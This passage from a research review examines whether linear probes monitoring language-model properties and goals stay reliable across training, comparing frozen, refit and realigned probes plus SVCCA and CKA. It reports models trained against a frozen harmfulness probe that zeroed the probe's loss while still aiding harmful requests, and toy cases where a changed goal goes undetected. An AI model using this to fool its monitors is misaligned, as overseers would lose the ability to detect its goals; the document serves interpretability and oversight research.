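The number of cells also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Each model had only four separately trained adapters (sets of extra LoRA matrices). The merged versions, which add the same matrices into the main weights, broke almost exactly the same cells as the unmerged ones. The fine-tuning results therefore depend on eight training runs, which Duan measured many times each. Repeating one kind of adapter with three random seeds changed the median drop by at most 0.024, which suggests that the results don't come from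 one unlucky run.

Probes that read the model's response did worse than those that read the prompt. In a check of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for responses and 0.030 for prompts. If a model's goal shows up mostly while it is acting, a probe for that goal would have to read the response, where frozen probes seem to be less reliable.

### Large threshold errors with almost no change in AUROC

Duan measured how well the frozen probes ranked examples, but not how they performed at a threshold fixed before the update. Shire and Kim measured this for probes that flag harmful prompts. Their main results, from November 2026, cover 16 public updates, such as from a base model to its chat version. They also tested two of these updates on a second dataset, giving 18 cases at the layer where the probe worked best. In each case, they set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts before the update,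 then kept the probe and threshold unchanged.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and no cell met Duan's criteria for a big drop or an unusable probe. The false-positive rate rose most between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B v0.1, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. The share of harmful prompts caught also rose, from 40% to 79%, so anyone who looked only at that share would have thought the probe had improved.

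The opposite happened between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the Mistral chat model. The false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it was, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. In a study of goals, using this probe at its fixed threshold would have made the property seem much rarer, even though the inputs were the same.

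Eight of the nine cells in the first phase of the study failed in one direction or the other, compared with three of nine in the second. The first phase mostly covered base models turned into chat models, and the second covered updates to later versions and stages. But Shire and Kim also gave the chat models in the first phase plain text, without the formatting they were trained on, so they don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

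A simple model accounts for most of the threshold errors. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The model supposes that the update changed nothing else about the distribution, so a prompt that used to score x now scores

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀.

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts whose score reaches the old threshold. The spread of the scores matters because a 1% threshold lies far out in the tail. With Gaussian scores, widening the spread by half raises the rate from 1% to about 6%, even if the mean stays the same. For the rate to reach 15% without a change in spread, the mean would have to rise by about 1.3 standard deviations.

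Shire and Kim registered predictions for 63 cells in the second phase before they had any evaluation scores for those cells. Their model's predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the cells, compared with 73.0% for a version that used only the change in mean. Most of the cells had hardly moved, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had moved, the full model reached 77% and the mean-only version 41%. Including the spread therefore improves the predictions, and a pure shift is too simple a description of many updates.

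The model can explain the change in the false-positive rate only after the fact, because it requires the later scores of the same prompts on which that rate is measured. For a practical check, Shire and Kim took the mean and spread from a separate stored set of benign prompts and assumed Gaussian scores. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of them. The check cleared 90% of the other cases.

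Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiments show that the subject of the training data can affect a probe's scores. They trained Mistral-7B v0.1 either on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After the same number of steps, the average error in the false-positive rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, was more than five times as large with safety training as with Alpaca. Safety training moved the average benign prompt by 22 to 51 standard deviations, compared with 16 to 29 for Alpaca. The movement was still almost at right angles to the probe, with a cosine of about 0.04, but it was large enough for this small overlap to change the scores a lot. They suggest that safety training moved benign prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, although they trained only one model per dataset.

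AUROC fell much less in Shire and Kim's fine-tunes than in Duan's, with a median fall of about 0.009 against 0.037 for Duan's LoRA cells. Shire and Kim leave the difference unexplained because the two studies used different models, datasets and training runs. The choice of layer may explain part of it. Duan included all six layers, whereas Shire and Kim's headline figures come from the best layer, and AUROC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers. A probe tracked at one hand-picked layer will probably look more stable than the same probe would at other layers.

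### Probes that keep working

Some probes still work after far more training than a short fine-tune involves. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would solve a given problem. One probe, fitted 200,000 steps into the pretraining of OLMo3-7B, had an AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one, more than 1.2 million steps later. For Apertus-8B, the AUROC of a probe fitted at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2,627,000.

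Each of these probes was a small transformer that took in the activations of every layer. A linear probe averaged only 0.581 on the same tasks. The transformer probes' result still shows that some relation between activations and success can last through most of pretraining. This may be partly because hard problems tend to stay hard, so a probe that recognised difficulty could keep ranking problems well.

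Liu and colleagues also damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. At the higher noise level, the model's average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. The probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.789 to 0.760. Here too, the probe ranked problems well by how likely the model was to solve them but predicted the average score badly, greatly underestimating the drop.

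Turning a base model into a chat model changes some properties much more than others. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied truthfulness and refusal in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They defined the truthfulness direction as the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. On six datasets, a probe built from this direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B classified statements in the chat version about as accurately as the chat version's own probe. The base probe's accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher.

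The refusal direction, built in the same way from harmful and harmless prompts, had very low cosine similarity between the base and chat models. Du and colleagues tested the directions by intervening on the activations. The chat model normally refused 98% of harmful prompts. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse every harmless prompt, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8%. The base direction partly worked on an intermediate model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, which refused 85% of harmless prompts when the direction was added.

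This is evidence about steering, and Du and colleagues didn't measure the AUROC of a frozen refusal probe. An old direction might still separate harmful from harmless prompts after losing most of its influence on the model's behavior. That would fit the stability of Duan's refusal-compliance probes, although Duan's updates were also much smaller and started from models that could already refuse. Tracking truthfulness can help a base model predict text, but refusal is largely a product of later training. If a goal is more like refusal in this respect, the good results for truthfulness probes are weak evidence about it.

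Reinforcement learning is the most relevant kind of training for questions about goals, and the evidence on it is thin. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the frozen probe's score fell at every checkpoint during training on a coding reward. But in a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the activations of models trained by reinforcement learning alone had hardly moved from the base model's, with a cosine of at least 0.9998 between them. A probe that keeps working after so little movement has been tested only weakly.

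### Simulated drift and real updates

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested a frozen classifier on simulated drift. They trained it to detect toxic comments from the last-token activations of two small Qwen models, after rescaling the activations to length 1. They then altered the activations with random noise, the same shift for every activation, or a rotation. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, which is chance level, at a noise level of 0.02 to 0.03, which they describe as a drift of about 1°. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring confidence would have given little warning.

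The noise was much larger than this description suggests. Sahoo and colleagues applied the 0.02 noise level to each coordinate separately. In 896 dimensions, this gives a noise vector of length about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, and adding it to a vector of length 1 turns that vector by about 31°.

Real training can move activations just as far with little harm to a probe's performance. In the distilled models described above, each prompt's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base model's, or an angle of 16° to 38°, but AUROC changed by at most about 0.01 on the main test set. This is probably because an update moves the activations for similar prompts in similar ways, so the differences between classes mostly survive. Independent noise moves each prompt's activations in a different direction, which can obscure those differences.

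Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse when they added the same vector to every input. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because a common shift doesn't change the order of the scores, and rescaling the shifted inputs to length 1 should change it only slightly. They caution that real updates may behave differently from their simulation. The simulation shows that enough noise of some kind will ruin a classifier, but it doesn't measure how often training does.

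### Training against a fixed probe

In all these cases, training did not reward the model for changing the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines training that does. The experimenters wanted to make models less willing to help with harmful requests. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no training to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted a probe for harmfulness at one layer, then fine-tuned each model for 50 steps to lower the probe's score on the model's own responses, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary requests.

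With a linear probe, the loss for each token of a response was max(0, 1 + w·h + b), which is zero once the token's score, w·h + b, is below −1. For any token above that level, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations is w. Training therefore pushes the activations of all such tokens in the same direction, whatever the response contains, and shifting them all together is an easy way to reduce the loss.

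When the probe stayed frozen, the loss fell to zero, but the models still helped with harmful requests, scoring above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which measures how fully a model complies. The average probe score fell for both harmful and harmless responses until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary and the probe stopped flagging them. New linear probes for harmfulness could still separate the two kinds of response, with an AUROC of 0.88 on the trained Mistral model and 0.90 on the trained Llama model, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

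When the experimenters instead kept updating the probe during training, harmful compliance fell substantially, and the probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° as it followed the changing activations. The models still rarely refused outright, and often reinterpreted the request as a harmless one or produced garbled text.

A frozen probe that has served as a training signal therefore provides almost no evidence that the property has gone. Developers could create a weaker form of the same pressure without putting the probe into the loss, by repeatedly discarding checkpoints that it flagged. Some of the checkpoints they kept would have shifted probe scores even though the property had not changed.

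## Refitting and realigning to tell a moved direction from lost information

When a frozen probe stops working, the property it reads may have moved to another direction or disappeared from the layer. In the toy model, swapping the coordinates and replacing paperclips with staples both lower the frozen probe's AUROC to 0.5. Running two more probes on the same inputs helps distinguish such cases.

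A refit probe is a new probe trained on the later checkpoint's activations with the old labels. A realigned probe keeps the old weights but applies them after a map converts the later activations to the earlier checkpoint's coordinates. Fitting the map requires running the same inputs through both checkpoints, but it doesn't require labels. After the swap in the toy, the refit and realigned probes both have an AUROC of 1. After the replacement, both stay at 0.5 because no linear probe can recover the paperclips pattern.

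| Frozen | Realigned | Refit | What the pattern suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The old direction still separates the examples | The readout changed, or the activations moved at right angles to the probe |
| Fails | Works | Works | The layer still encodes the property, in different coordinates | The map and the new probe rely on something else that goes with the label |
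| Fails | Fails | Works | A linear probe can read the property, but the map can't recover the old scores | The map had too few inputs, or the new probe reads a different property |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | No linear probe can read the property at this layer and position | The property moved elsewhere or became nonlinear, or there were too few labels |
| Fails | Works | Fails | The refit had too few labels | The labels contain errors that the old probe had averaged out |
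| Works | Fails | Works | The map fits badly | The test inputs differ from those used to fit the map |

Refitting or realigning a probe usually restores part of the accuracy it lost, so the sizes of the accuracy gaps matter more than whether the probe works or fails.

### How a realignment map works

Let H be the matrix whose rows are the early checkpoint's activations on n inputs, and let H′ be the matrix of the later checkpoint's activations on the same inputs, in the same order. Subtracting each matrix's average row from all its rows removes any shift that all inputs share. The next step is to find a matrix M that minimizes the sum of squared differences between H′M and H.

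Orthogonal Procrustes finds the best map that uses only rotations and reflections. It first computes H′ᵀH, which measures how strongly each new coordinate is associated with each old one. A singular value decomposition then splits that matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, written UΣVᵀ. Dropping the stretch gives the map, Q = UVᵀ. In the toy example's swap, H′ᵀH has an entry of 4 linking the new second number to the old first, an entry of 0.16 linking the new first to the old second, and zeros elsewhere, so Q swaps the two numbers back.

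A ridge map can also stretch, skew and discard directions. Its formula is

A = (H′ᵀH′ + λI)⁻¹H′ᵀH,

where λ sets a penalty on large entries. Together with the subtraction of the averages, this makes an affine map. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, A has almost 17 million entries. If there are fewer inputs than dimensions and no penalty, A can usually reproduce H exactly on the inputs used to fit it, whatever training did to the model. Only a test on other inputs means anything.

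Two controls test whether the fitted map explains a probe's recovery. In the shuffled-pair control, the experimenter matches each later activation with the early activation of a different input and fits the map again. This keeps the overall distribution of activations but destroys the correspondence between inputs. The other control replaces the fitted map with a random rotation. If a probe recovered under either control, its recovery with the original map would be poor evidence that the map shows where the property moved.

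### What refitting and realignment recover

The largest set of results comes from Duan, who found that fine-tuning often breaks frozen safety probes. Across 42 cases, refitting the probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested realignment on 216 cases covering three kinds of update, fitting one map for each model, update and layer on prompts not used for testing. In 105 cases, the frozen probe hadn't degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, while the shuffled and random controls made the probes much worse.

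A case counted as repaired if the map recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This rule is lenient for probes that started above 0.90, but the recovered scores are stronger evidence. Frozen probes for personal information lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness probes rose slightly above their original score, from 0.951 to between 0.954 and 0.958. A map that only undid a movement would restore the old score, so some of this gain must come from elsewhere, perhaps from later activations that separate the classes better. Duan doesn't specify the kind of map, so we can't tell from this result whether a rotation would have been enough.

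In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs tested. Probes also failed when moved between models trained from different random seeds, in all six pairs tested. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 paired activations restored performance in all nine cases. In three of these cases, Dingeto also tested more restricted maps. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Maps limited to a change of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost none of it, while a non-rotational change of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly all of it.

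Only one of those three cases compared two checkpoints of the same model, so the finding that rotation recovers half is weak evidence about changes during training. The models were also small, with at most 160 million parameters. Still, the result shows that researchers who use only Procrustes could mistake a stretched representation for a lost one.

The results from reinforcement learning are less reassuring. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the probe read which task the prompt had assigned to a particular name. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when it was frozen and to 0.792 when it was refitted at each checkpoint, so refitting recovered only about half of the drop. The rest could mean that the model encoded the assignments less clearly, which would fit the fall in the model's own accuracy on the task during the run. But refit accuracy showed no clear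 trend in another analysis of the same run, and nobody tried realignment. The paper warns that the gap between the two probes doesn't measure how much of the change is rotation and how much is lost information.

Two experiments by Dingeto show what real loss looks like. In the first, Dingeto trained a version of Pythia-160M with extra classifiers that rewarded it for keeping 64 chosen words readable from one layer. New probes detected those words with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of ordinary training without the classifiers, new probes scored only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps 0.79 to 0.81, close to the 0.77 to 0.79 of a model that had never had the classifiers. In the second, Dingeto trained models to keep their activations close to an approximate reconstruction of them. Refit probes lost accuracy here too, although the models predicted text as well as before. The comparison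 can therefore detect a loss that doesn't show in behaviour, at least when the loss is large.

### Ranking can return without the threshold

Realignment may restore the order of a probe's scores but leave them too high or too low. Shire and Kim tested this with ridge and Procrustes maps on nine cases from each phase of their study and on nine fine-tuning runs. They fitted the maps on stored benign prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. The realigned probes passed a test adapted from Duan's AUROC criteria in every case, but the frozen probes had already passed it, so the result is little evidence that the maps helped.

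The false-positive rate was further off. With the ridge map, it differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With Procrustes, it was off by that much in six, four and three of the nine cases in the three groups. At the layer where the probe worked best, the ridge map was still no worse than leaving the probe alone in all seven updates that Shire and Kim checked for this.

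Shrinkage is one possible reason for the ridge map's errors. A least-squares prediction varies less than the quantity it predicts. If the map accounts for 80% of the variance in the old scores, the realigned scores have only √0.8, or about 89%, of the old spread. With Gaussian scores, a threshold set for 1% false positives would then produce about 0.46%. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In an earlier run, Shire and Kim correctly predicted that Procrustes would calibrate better than ridge in most updates, but they predicted the exact spreads incorrectly.

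To get a particular false-positive rate, one can reset the threshold using the updated model's scores on stored benign prompts. In the first phase, this brought the rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. In a study of goals, however, the same step would hide a real change if training had made the model more likely to act on its goal by shifting the goal feature upwards. Resetting the threshold or subtracting the average activation would remove that shift along with everything else that had moved.

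Realignment can also harm the ranking. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent anonymous study, *Fighting the Drift*, that carried probes through the post-training of two models. Realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen and refit probes, but it could fall short of the refit probe or even do worse than the frozen one. Duan's 111 repairs out of 111 may therefore reflect the small size of the fine-tunes more than a general rule.

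### A refit probe may read something else

A refit probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples at the later checkpoint, which may differ from what the old probe detected. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang raised a related worry about probes trained to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Researchers took high accuracy as a sign that ELMo encoded grammar, but a powerful enough probe could learn the task by itself, using the activations only to identify each word.

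Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can score well on them only by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Popular nonlinear probes had low selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech slightly better than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective, so someone comparing accuracy alone could have chosen the wrong layer.

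Linear probes are less able to memorise than more complex probes, but the difference is smaller than their simplicity suggests. Duan's probes each had thousands of weights and at most 595 training examples, so they could fit almost any labelling of the training set. Testing on new examples guards against this, unless they share features with the old ones that the probe could have memorised. A study of goals that built its inputs from a few dozen templates would have this problem. As a control, it could give each template a random label and check whether a probe trained on those labels could predict them on new inputs from the same templates.

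Control tasks don't help when the activations encode a correlate of the label. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives an example from a task about what a box contains after a series of moves. A probe scored 0.54 to 0.87 at recovering the box's original contents, but only 0.00 to 0.29 at recovering its current contents. Safety probes have a milder version of the problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on one set of prompts wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts in another set that sounded harmful but weren't.

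The correlate that the probe detects can also change between checkpoints. Suppose the early probe detects whether a plan serves the model's goal, and the refit probe detects whether the plan mentions paperclips. Both would have the same AUROC on ordinary paperclip plans, so researchers would conclude that no information was lost. Test inputs that distinguish the two properties would help, such as plans that mention paperclips but wouldn't produce any.

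Better separation at the later checkpoint can also hide a loss. In Shire and Kim's study, refitting changed AUROC very little overall, but it raised it in all eight comparisons between a base model and its chat version, by a median of 0.006. Chat training presumably gives a model more ways to recognise harmful requests. If it had also weakened the original feature, the new cues could have offset that loss.

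AUROC can also hide lost information when the probe is refit, because it flattens near 1. With two Gaussian classes whose averages are 6 standard deviations apart, AUROC is about 0.99999. Halving that distance lowers it only to 0.983, so training could remove half the separation between the classes while the refit probe still scored very well. Testing on harder examples, or measuring the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, would show the loss sooner.

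### A flexible map can hide the change

Using no labels seems to protect realignment from these problems, but a little algebra shows that it doesn't. The realigned probe's score for a later activation h′ is h′Aw. Substituting the formula for A gives

h′Aw = h′(H′ᵀH′ + λI)⁻¹H′ᵀ(Hw).

The last factor, Hw, contains the old probe's scores on the fitting inputs, and the rest is the ordinary ridge regression formula. Realigning with a ridge map is therefore the same as training a new linear probe on the later activations to reproduce the old probe's scores. It will succeed if anything in the later activations predicts those scores on inputs like the ones used for fitting.

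A variant of the toy shows how refitting and realigning can mislead. Suppose training replaces the paperclips pattern with the staples pattern, but the layer also keeps a weak record of whether the plan would make paperclips. The activations become (t, 0.2u, 0.1s). The readout still uses only the second number, so the model now pursues staples. The frozen probe's AUROC is 0.5, while the refit probe uses the third number and gets 1. The realigned probe also gets 1, even if the map can only rotate, because the rotation that best matches the old activations moves the third number into the second position. These results usually suggest a harmless change of coordinates, but here the goal has changed from paperclips to staples.

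Real models probably keep many records of this kind, because a model has to represent what a plan would do before it can accept or reject the plan. Dingeto's results for different seeds support the same conclusion. If an affine map can carry a probe between two separately trained models, then a successful map between two checkpoints shows only that both encode the property in some linear form, not that one representation persisted through training.

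The shuffled-pair control doesn't detect this problem, because the map needs the true pairs to find the substitute. Restricting the map helps somewhat. An experimenter can start with the simplest map and add freedom only until the probe works again. The map that restores the probe then describes the movement. Shire and Kim did something close to this. Correcting each coordinate's average and spread brought the false-positive rate back near its target, and correcting the averages alone gave about 76% of that improvement, so most of the movement for those probes was a simple shift. But even a rotation can substitute one feature for another, as the toy's variant shows.

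The choice of fitting inputs matters too. Shire and Kim's correction worked when they estimated it from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. With only 1% harmful prompts, the false-positive rate on one dataset was about five to ten times its target. In a study of goals, fitting the map on text unrelated to the goal would make it less likely to pick up a substitute for the goal feature. But if the goal feature never varies in that text, the fit can't determine where the feature moved, and a harmless rotation could look like a loss. Comparing maps fitted on goal-related and unrelated text would be more informative than using either alone.

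### Whether the angle between probes measures drift

Another method is to compare the old and new probes directly, using the cosine of the angle between their weights. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a direction that separates test prompts from real use. The direction is the average activation on prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" minus the average on prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", computed from 16 pairs.

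In the OLMo-3 models, the directions from three successive stages of post-training were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998 (angles below 4°). Their cosines with the base model's direction were only 0.72 (about 44°) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34°) for the 32-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning, the first of these stages, therefore seems to have moved the direction much more than the later stages did.

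These directions are differences between averages, so unlike the weights of a trained probe, they don't depend on how anyone trained a classifier. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ and average activations that differ by δ, the best probe weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. A penalty on large weights, the usual form of regularisation, moves the probe's direction back towards δ. A reasonable approximation to the resulting weights is (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where a larger λ means a stronger penalty.

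For example, let δ be (1, 1) at both checkpoints. Each coordinate has variance 1 at the early checkpoint. Training raises the variance of the second coordinate to 9, perhaps because the model now represents the topic more strongly there.

| Penalty λ | Early weights, rescaled | Later weights, rescaled | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0.11) | 38.7° |
| 100 | (1, 1) | (1, 0.93) | 2.2° |

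The difference between the classes hasn't moved in either row. Without a penalty, the angle is still larger than most rotations researchers have reported between base models and their successors, but it nearly disappears with a strong penalty. Two probes fitted to the same later checkpoint, one without a penalty and one with a strong penalty, would differ by about 36°.

The penalty also affects other measures of drift. Shire and Kim's largest fall in AUROC at any layer was 0.106 with the penalty they chose, but 0.157 with a common default that penalises weights much less. Across all layers, Procrustes calibrated better than ridge in six of seven updates with the default penalty, but in only two of seven with the chosen one.

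An angle between probes from different checkpoints therefore needs a baseline. The angle between probes fitted to different samples from a single checkpoint, with the same penalty and scaling, shows how much of it is noise. Comparing the rotation with that of directions for other properties helps to show whether it is unusually large. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* made this comparison with 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety. Under distillation, the control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction, so the safety direction's rotation probably reflects how training moved the activations in general.

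Even an accurately measured angle doesn't show whether the goal changed. The toy's swap rotates the paperclips direction by 90° without changing the goal, while its change of readout reverses the goal at an angle of 0°. Heidari and colleagues' OLMo-3 results hint at the second problem, because adding the direction to a model's activations had a larger effect at each successive stage of training, although the direction itself had almost stopped moving.

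### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Another approach is to define the probe so that a rotation can't affect it. A linear probe trained with the usual squared penalty on its weights can be written as a weighted sum of its training activations, w = Σαᵢhᵢ. The experimenter can store the coefficients αᵢ in place of w, run the same training inputs through the later checkpoint, and build w′ = Σαᵢh′ᵢ. The new score is

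h′·w′ = Σαᵢ(h′·h′ᵢ).

It depends only on dot products between activations at one checkpoint. A rotation preserves these dot products, so the scores stay the same and there is no need to fit a map. A stretch changes the dot products and can change the scores.

For a probe that is just the difference between two class averages, rebuilding it in this way is the same as refitting it. For logistic regression, the rebuilt probe is a stricter test than a refit, because its coefficients stay frozen and can't adapt to a new correlate. Rebuilding doesn't solve the problem in the toy's variant, though. The difference between the averages there is (0, 0, 0.2), so the rebuilt probe reads the leftover record of paperclips and again gives an AUROC of 1.

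Anchor-based probes use the same idea with angles. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose 300 to 600 examples as anchors and described each new input by the angle between its activations and those of each anchor. A linear probe took this list of angles as input. The list has the same length for every model. Rotating all activations or scaling them uniformly doesn't change the angles, but adding the same vector to all of them does.

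The main version joins the activations of all layers before measuring the angles. Bakker and Louizos used it to move probes between separately trained models, a harder test than moving them between checkpoints. For each type of task, the moved probes kept on average at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the target model. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose layers have the same width.

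They also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse requests. The anchor-based probes, which combined several layers, held up better than both ordinary probes and anchor-based probes that used a single layer. Part of the advantage may therefore come from combining layers rather than from the anchors. In a study of goals, combining layers could hide a change confined to one layer, because that change would have little effect on the overall angle.

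A probe for predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUROC of only 52.4% when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached about 78.5%. The information was there, but it was encoded differently than in the other models. So an anchor-based probe's failure at a later checkpoint doesn't show that the property has gone, and a refit probe is still needed to check.

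A probe's success can also be uninformative because it can come from the broad arrangement of the inputs. In one test, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors between models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, but the probes kept more than 90% of their original AUROC. A probe that works with most of its anchors mismatched must be relying on the broad arrangement, so it might still score well if training moved a small group of inputs, such as the plans that would make paperclips.

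## How SVCCA and CKA compare two checkpoints

SVCCA and CKA compare one layer's activations at two checkpoints and summarize their similarity as a single number, usually between 0 and 1. They don't use a probe, whereas realignment needs no new labels but starts from a probe trained on labelled examples.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the early checkpoint's activations on n inputs, and let Y hold the later checkpoint's activations on the same inputs in the same order. Both methods first centre the matrices by subtracting each column's average from that column.

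With a language model, the researcher also has to choose which token positions supply the rows. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses one row per problem, from the last token of the input. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019), which introduced CKA for comparing neural networks, used one row for each of 75,804 tokens in its tests of translation models. If a model encodes its goal only at certain positions, a comparison that omits those positions can't detect a change in the goal.

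### SVCCA step by step

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a neuron by the list of values it outputs across all the inputs, which is one column of X. A layer is the set of patterns that weighted sums of its columns can produce, and two layers are similar if they can produce similar patterns. The method has four steps.

1. Apply a singular value decomposition to each centred matrix. This finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance, and so on.
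2. Keep the leading directions until they account for a chosen share of the variance, usually 99%, and drop the rest.
3. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to what remains. CCA finds the weighted sum of early columns and the weighted sum of later columns that correlate most strongly with each other. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds the best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, which gives ρ₂, and continues until one checkpoint has no directions left.
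4. Average the k correlations: SVCCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ)/k.

The second step is needed because CCA doesn't distinguish useful directions from noise. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a layer with 50 directions and two larger layers that each contain those 50 plus 150 others. The extra directions are noise in one of the larger layers and useful in the other, but comparing the small layer with either one gives the same correlations. Dropping directions with little variance removes the noise if the noise is small. When they restricted a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier to its 25 leading SVCCA directions, the classifier lost almost no accuracy.

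The SVCCA paper defines its 99% rule in two ways. The main text applies it to variance, while the appendix applies it to the sum of singular values, whose squares are proportional to variance. Suppose a layer encodes only a topic and a goal feature one-tenth as large. The topic accounts for 99.01% of the variance but only 91% of the sum of singular values. The main text's rule therefore drops the goal feature, so the score can't reflect changes to it, while the appendix's rule keeps both.

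### Weighting the correlations by size

A plain average gives every correlation the same weight. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that equal weighting makes two layers look less alike than they are. They compared layers of image classifiers and recurrent language models partway through training with the same layers at the end. Many correlations were still changing well after performance had settled.

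Morcos and colleagues compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and picked out the 100 patterns that matched best and the 100 that matched worst. The best-matching patterns stayed stable for the rest of training, while the others soon stopped correlating with the layer. The researchers concluded that the unstable patterns were probably noise that the network didn't need.

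Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA, replaces the average with

α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … ,

where the weights α add up to 1. To find αᵢ, take the i-th pattern that CCA found at one of the checkpoints, scale it to length 1, compute its dot product with each of that checkpoint's columns, and add up the absolute values. Dividing by the total over all patterns gives the weight. A pattern that accounts for more of the original activations therefore counts for more. The score depends on which checkpoint supplies the weights, so comparing early with late can give a different number from comparing late with early.

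In a test on synthetic data, Morcos and colleagues mixed a shared signal with unrelated noise in 200 artificial neurons. As the share of noise grew, the plain average of the correlations fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and the weighted average hardly fell. But they had made the noise much smaller than the signal, which they say is typical of real networks, so weighting by size was bound to help.

Morcos and colleagues treat a pattern as noise if it keeps changing while performance stays the same. But a schemer's goal might also change this way if it floats, as in the objection that Carlsmith credits to Grace. A weighting that suppresses small, unstable patterns might therefore suppress the evidence that a goal had floated.

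### CKA as a comparison of two tables

CKA compares the relations between inputs. The most common version, linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA compares the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which each have a row and a column for every input. Each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activations, and a large positive entry means that the layer represents those inputs as similar. If each table is written out as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Their dot product is ‖YᵀX‖², and their lengths are ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖. The formula therefore gives the same answer without building the tables, which matters when there are tens of thousands of inputs.

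The kernel version of CKA fills the tables with a different measure of similarity, commonly exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activations and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The score is the cosine between the two tables after subtracting the row and column averages from each. Kornblith and colleagues found that the kernel and linear versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, and linear CKA has become the usual choice.

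CKA gives extra weight to directions with a lot of variance. Let uᵢ be the early checkpoint's i-th singular pattern, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be its squared singular value, which is proportional to its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for the later checkpoint. Then

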